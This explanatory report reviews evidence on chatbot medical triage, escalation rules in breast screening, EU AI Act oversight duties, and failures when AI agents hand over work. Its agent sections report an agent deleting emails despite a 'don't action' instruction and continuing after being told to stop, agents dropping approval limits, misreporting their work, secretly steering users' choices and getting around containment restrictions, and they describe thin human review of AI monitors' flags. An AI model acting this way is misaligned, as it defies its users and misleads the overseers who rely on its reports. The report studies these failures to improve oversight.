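Longer conversations can also go wrong. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, NPR, 2026) describes an Oxford study in which people read a medical scenario and consulted a chatbot about it. Only 43 percent then chose the right next step. One user who described the worst headache of their life was told to go to hospital, while another, who described the same emergency without that phrase, was told to take aspirin and stay home. The models gave accurate advice when they received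 the scenario directly, according to UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*. OpenAI replied that the study had used an older version and that it had since corrected some of the problems.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful criticism. The researchers gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency cases 17 percent of the time. The rate was 50 percent when the researchers rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer freely, and 21 percent when they asked for a single letter in reply to the same rewritten messages.

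The 50 percent figure overstates the problem. All of these answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours", but many included advice to be seen the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scale had no level for "today", so it couldn't represent that advice properly. A doctor who checked a sample of the answers rated 20 of 23 as safe.

The asthma case without test results is harder to explain. With the original prompt, the newer models sent the patient to the emergency department in only 4 of 12 answers, and they did no better in the other formats. Either the models make the same mistake or the case is not a clear emergency. The three doctors who set the correct answers for the original study thought it was, but the doctor who checked the newer answers disagreed. Much of the 52 percent therefore depends on a single judgment about asthma.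 A hospital would have to settle that kind of disagreement before setting any escalation threshold.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was not available in Australia. Other tests of newer chatbots have used different cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them with questions about breathing problems.

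| Cases | Chatbots | High-risk cases under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychiatric emergencies | 15 chatbots together | 23 of 415 (5.5%) |
| High-risk breathing problems | ChatGPT-5.5 | 4 of 50 (8%) |
| | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| | Grok 4.1 | 11 of 50 (22%) |

These rates are well below 52 percent, but they don't show how much chatbots have improved, because the cases differ. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reported that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from its GPT-5.5 Instant model than in those from older models or other physicians. The new model was also more likely to ask for missing information when necessary. Both improvements address the right problems, but OpenAI did not say how often the new model still misses an emergency. Crisis responses may need more work. In *Large language models for late-life depression*,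 ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in only 12 of 30 answers, and the two other chatbots did worse.

### Escalation to clinicians in practice

Breast screening has some of the clearest rules for passing cases from AI to clinicians. In Britain, two people normally read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes the GEMINI study, which added AI after this process. When the human readers had cleared a woman but the AI would have recalled her for more tests, the case went to a panel of two or three senior readers, who saw the areas that the AI had marked. The rule specifies when to escalate a case, who reviews it, and that the panel should recall women even for subtle signs. A member of the study team timed the extra reviews with a stopwatch.

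An earlier program similarly used AI as an extra reader. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* reports that the program found 5 to 13 percent more cancers, mostly small invasive ones, with little change in the number of women recalled. So for every 100 cancers the human readers found, they had cleared at least 5 to 13 other women who had cancer.

MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. Mammograms with the highest risk score went to two radiologists and the rest to one. Results published in 2025 showed 44 percent fewer readings and 29 percent more cancers detected than when two radiologists read every mammogram.

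In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these cancers probably grew after the screening, so not all of them were misses. The trial is strong evidence that AI can safely decide who gets a second reader, but it did not test leaving out the radiologist altogether.

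How much work AI saves radiologists depends on its role in screening. In their review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière conclude that using AI to sort mammograms consistently halves radiologists' workload. Replacing the second reader with AI may just create more disagreements for a third person to settle.

There is less evidence outside screening on how often a system fails to pass a case to a person. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* tested a symptom checker on real incidents from 2010 to 2021 that Sweden's health care inspectorate had classed as problems with triage or advice. The checker gave a safe answer in 96 percent of tests where the patient had needed immediate care, but in only 78 percent at the next level of urgency. As with the asthma case, it did worse on the less obvious emergencies.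 However, the testers entered details from written case histories, and a patient might have described the symptoms less clearly.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

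- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

Another article requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A nurse who can override the system but has 1,000 messages to check arguably lacks the support.

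Article 14 does not specify when a system must pass a case to a person, so the provider and the hospital still have to set the deferral threshold. A safe state is also harder to define for a triage system than for a machine tool. If a nurse stops the software that answers patients' messages, patients will keep sending them, and someone has to take over answering. The hospital needs a plan for this, as it does for a failure of its electronic records.

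These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, which include triage of emergency patients. For AI in products that already need an independent safety check, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. A consumer chatbot may fall outside both groups, because the classification depends largely on what the provider says the system is for. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

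### Does oversight continue after launch?

A deferral threshold that works at launch can stop working after a change in patients, staff or model. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) says a clinic would have to set its threshold before use, recheck it as the mix of patients changes, and decide who reviews the deferred cases.

Many hospitals have not done basic checks on the models they use. Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61 percent of US hospitals using predictive models had tested their accuracy on the hospital's own data, and 44 percent had tested them for bias. The survey dates from 2023, so practice may have improved since. But a single test would have counted, so the share of hospitals that kept checking their models was probably lower. Hospitals can also be slow to respond to evidence that a model performs poorly.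 Some kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model for years after the Michigan study.

The program that used AI as an extra reader of mammograms kept measuring its results after its two pilot phases, and the benefit held up in daily use. OpenAI automatically monitors health conversations in ChatGPT and says that the share of answers with a possible factual error fell by 71 percent in two months. That is useful, but a factually correct answer can still tell someone with asthma to wait when they need a doctor. The monitoring doesn't show whether people who needed a doctor went to one.

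Outside researchers struggle to keep up because companies replace their models so often. When Weilnhammer and colleagues tried to repeat some failed tests in August 2026, less than five months after the first round, two of the 15 chatbots were no longer available through the service they had used.

Hospitals can check their own systems more easily, but they have to look at the cases that the system did not pass on. Reviewers see only the deferred ones, so they can't notice an emergency that the system kept. A hospital could have a clinician review a random sample of the rest. If 90 of these cases contain no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3.3 percent, the threshold in the basic rule:

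0.967 × 0.967 × … (90 times) = about 0.05.

If the system got 3.3 percent of the kept cases wrong, a sample of 90 would contain no errors only about one time in 20. Possible emergencies need a separate and much larger sample because their threshold was about 0.2 percent. Showing that the error rate is below that would take roughly 1,800 cases without a mistake.

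## What goes wrong when AI agents hand over unfinished work?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser or an email account, and chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. It often has to hand over in the middle of a job, after it has sent emails or changed files, whereas a chatbot that answers patients' messages can pass a case to a person before it has done anything.

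Agents hand work to people, to other agents, and to themselves. They hand it to themselves when a job produces more text than the model can process at once and the agent has to continue from a summary. In tests, these summaries usually kept the goal but often lost the user's rules about what the agent must not do. Agents also drop conditions when they delegate work to each other.

### An early map of failures

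*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 records of agents working in teams. Four of its categories directly concern handoffs.

| What the agent did | Share of all failures |
| --- | --- |
| Did not recognize when to stop | 12.4% |
| Did not ask for clarification | 6.8% |
| Lost earlier parts of the conversation | 2.8% |
| Withheld information from another agent | 0.85% |

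These are shares of the failures found, so they don't show how often a team fails. They also changed between versions of the paper.

Failures to stop or to ask made up 19.2 percent of all failures, about five times the share for lost and withheld information. Unclear rules may therefore have caused these teams more trouble than missing facts. But withheld information is harder to spot in a record than an agent carrying on too long, because the reader has to know what each agent knew. Cemri and colleagues also tested two fixes, which improved results by 9.4 and 15.6 percent.

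### How an agent loses an instruction

When the text a model is processing nears its length limit, the software that runs the agent has the model summarize the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. The same model writes the summary and works from it, but afterwards it has only the summary, and there is nobody to ask about what was left out.

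In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, but this time it deleted more than 200 emails. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that the real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction.

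The evidence for this is Yue's own account. She had deleted instructions to "be proactive" from the agent's files, and thought she might have missed one. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails, but adds that Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop. The lost instruction could explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after she told the agent to stop. Yue also needed a stop control that worked from her phone.

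*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 runs of a similar task with a smaller open model. The agent never deleted an email without approval before its context was compacted into a summary, but it did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions.

| Instruction in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with unapproved deletions |
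| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| Lost | 75 | 28 (37%) |

Repeating the instruction straight after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have continued because the compaction summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned a request to suggest deletions into a plan to delete promotional emails and spam.

Wang and colleagues then inserted instructions into long records of chats, tool use and online research, and found that summaries of these records kept 17 percent of the instructions on average. Marking an instruction as important raised the share kept, but only from 24 to 38 percent for one summarizer. Summaries of short conversations kept far more.

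### Do stronger models keep the rules?

More capable models lose instructions too. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. The first message prohibited copying the original program, basing the new one on it and using the internet. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

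About one rule survived ten summaries, but almost none would have if every summary had lost the same 31 percent of the remaining rules. This is partly because models omit rules at different rates. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, although both had instructions from the software to keep any constraints that should persist.

An agent can reopen its files to see what it has built, but the rules exist only in the conversation, so if compaction drops them, the agent can't recover them. The loss is also hard to notice because an agent can finish the program without the rules. For the two models that could process the most text, compacting more often made no measurable difference to scores. Some agents broke the rules, but they began before the first compaction, so forgetting can't explain why they started.

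Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction.

| Type of instruction | Lost in the next summary |
| --- | --- |
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

An AI model judged whether each instruction had survived. The overall loss was 19 percent by its judgments and 24.5 percent by those of a model from another company. Models released since then may write better summaries.

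Wang and colleagues tested a remedy in which a small model reads only the user's messages, copies any lasting instructions onto a separate list and attaches the list to the summary. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of the instructions. When a model had to choose between two actions, one of which obeyed the instruction, it chose correctly 93 to 96 percent of the time with the list and about 54 percent of the time with the summary alone, which is close to guessing.

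A simpler precaution is to put permanent rules in the system prompt, the instructions that the software typically supplies again after each compaction. Neither method guarantees that the agent will follow the rules. For actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting emails, it would be safer if the email software blocked deletions until the user approved them, because this does not depend on the agent's memory.

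### Delegating to another agent

Suppose a hospital's agent is arranging for the woman with the chest infection to go home. Her doctor tells it to order home oxygen but not to confirm the order until the doctor has seen her last blood test. The agent asks the supplier's agent only to "arrange home oxygen". The supplier's agent has a clear task and no reason to wait, so it confirms the order.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports failures like this in more than 2,500 recorded runs in which agents worked for different people or organizations. When agents delegated a task, they sometimes dropped or altered approval requirements or price limits. Some acted on expired approvals. Lead agents often filed their final report before the other agents had replied, especially in larger teams.

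Agents also reported documents as "not provided" when another agent had them and nobody had asked for them. Whether agents asked depended mostly on whether the task named the agent that held the document. A person reading such a report can't tell whether the document doesn't exist or the agent never looked for it.

No agent in these runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One lead agent filed a report citing "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the pages itself. Doctors often accept a colleague's diagnosis in the same way, but they can at least examine the patient and notice that something doesn't fit.

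Even an accurate warning can have no effect. In one scenario, a security agent marked a malicious software package "BLOCK", and the release agent shipped it anyway. The warning arrived, but the system gave the security agent no power to stop the release. The nurses who fetched the instruments for Elaine Bromiley were in a similar position.

Some negotiating agents repeated the agreed terms to each other before filing so that both records matched. These agents did better, but the study did not test whether this practice, known as read-back, was the reason. Shekkizhar and colleagues relied partly on automated tagging and make claims only about which failures occur, not how often.

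Checking only the final result would miss many of these failures. In one dispute over a service contract, both agents filed the same settlement and it passed all ten checks, but the vendor's agent had disclosed confidential information about the cause of an outage.

### Reporting to a person

An agent's last message to its user is also a handoff, and often the only account of the work the user reads. A user who is told that a summary of 40 patient records is ready will assume it covers all 40. If the agent couldn't open three of them and doesn't say so, the user can't tell from the summary that they are missing.

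Agents also sometimes misreport their own work. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded one agent reporting "Approved and filed" although its lead agent could find no record of the approval, and others blaming a missing result on a tool they had not yet used.

Agents may also fail to stop when something blocks them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) lists incidents from 2026 at the leading AI companies. In some, agents got around restrictions meant to contain them. The list includes unintended actions by Anthropic's models during evaluations and internal use, which the company described in an October report.

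A restriction should act as an abort threshold, like the limit on attempts to insert a breathing tube. An agent that meets one should give up its plan, report what blocked it and wait. But a restriction can look like an ordinary obstacle, such as a broken link, that a useful agent is supposed to get past. Developers therefore have to make clear which obstacles the agent may work around and which ones it must ask about.

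### What should an escalation package contain?

The person who takes over from a stuck agent has usually been working on something else, so the agent should send an escalation package with everything the person needs to decide what happens next. The table shows what it might contain if the oxygen supplier can't deliver in time for the woman with the chest infection.

| Item | Example |
| --- | --- |
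| Decision needed, and by when | Should she stay another night? Her transport leaves at 16:00. |
| Task state | She still needs oxygen, and there is none at her house. |
| Obstacle, and what the agent has tried | Two suppliers can't deliver before tomorrow. |
| Actions already taken | The agent has offered her bed to another patient from 17:00. |
| Instructions still in force | Her doctor must see the last blood test before anyone confirms an oxygen order. |
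| Sources | Links to the suppliers' replies and the blood test. |
| Interim action and fallback | The agent has put her transport on hold. If nobody answers by 15:30, it calls the senior nurse. |

The actions already taken are easy to forget, because an agent asking for help may seem not to have done anything yet. In this example, somebody has to deal with the bed even if the doctor decides at once. The package also has to be short, because extra reading makes every deferral take longer. None of the studies above tested whether people decide better with a package like this.

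Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a standard way to record such exchanges. Under CHAP, people and agents share a workspace with a permanent log of who assigned a task, who accepted it, what evidence they used, and how and why a person changed the result.

CHAP treats abstention as a separate event, so an agent that declines to decide can be distinguished from one that has crashed or timed out. An agent that needs an answer from a person can request a review. In the paper's example, an agent handling a refund proposes a credit above its limit and requests a review. The reviewer changes the amount and records the reason. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so another reviewer must join the decision. At the end of a shift, the handoff becomes a portable record attached to the work instead of a chat message.

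CHAP is still a draft. Two versions of the software, written in different programming languages, pass the same technical tests. This shows that they follow the format, but not that people who take over understand the task better or make fewer mistakes. CHAP can record an abstention only if the agent detects that it should abstain. Researchers could test the protocol by giving agents tasks with a hidden obstacle, then comparing the decisions people make after receiving a CHAP record or an ordinary message.

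### Passing review and decisions to AI

AI companies now use agents to check the work of other agents. Pistillo and colleagues describe how companies are delegating three parts of AI research to agents: the work itself, the review of that work, and decisions such as whether to release a model. The companies remain responsible for the results, much as a nurse remains responsible for a patient after connecting them to a monitor, whereas a change of shift passes responsibility to another nurse.

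People review very little of what the agents do. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week on the company's most-used internal platform, and people read about 50 of them. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so the platform must produce 50 to 100 million a week, of which people read no more than 0.0001 percent. OpenAI's figures imply that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of its internal coding sessions go to a person.

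Most transcripts are probably harmless and nobody could read millions of them, so these shares may be less alarming than they look. The number of serious problems that both the monitors and the reviewers miss matters more, but it can't be estimated from the 50 transcripts, because they all come from cases that a monitor had flagged. Reviewers also rely on AI filtering and summaries, which could leave out the important part. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summaries or the human review.

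In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to end the run. The reviewer may have needed time to understand what was happening, or may have had to find someone with the authority to stop it. These causes need different remedies, so companies should record when a reviewer recognizes a problem as well as when the run ends.

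A surge of flags would make the delay longer. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags, which people would need 100 weeks to read at 50 a week. Reviewers would no doubt work faster in an emergency, but the requests for help would arrive together, as they did from Waymo's cars in the power cut.

Companies also have a reason to reduce human involvement. Anthropic reports that around 80 percent of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for human input. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad request while people supervised and approved the result. Pistillo and colleagues see this as an early sign that agents will take over decisions, but people still decide on large training runs and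 releases.

Human approval is a weak safeguard if people tend to accept whatever the agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option their agent was secretly promoting. They don't say how often people would have chosen it anyway, so the size of the agent's influence is unclear.

Under one proposal, companies would list the decisions that only people may make and report how long it takes to fix flagged problems. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not said which ones. The proposal would also have companies plant known flaws in the agents' work and count how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. US airport security already tests its staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. No AI company has published such a test of its human reviewers. Reviewers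 would probably do better on the test than in their everyday work, because people who suspect a test pay closer attention.
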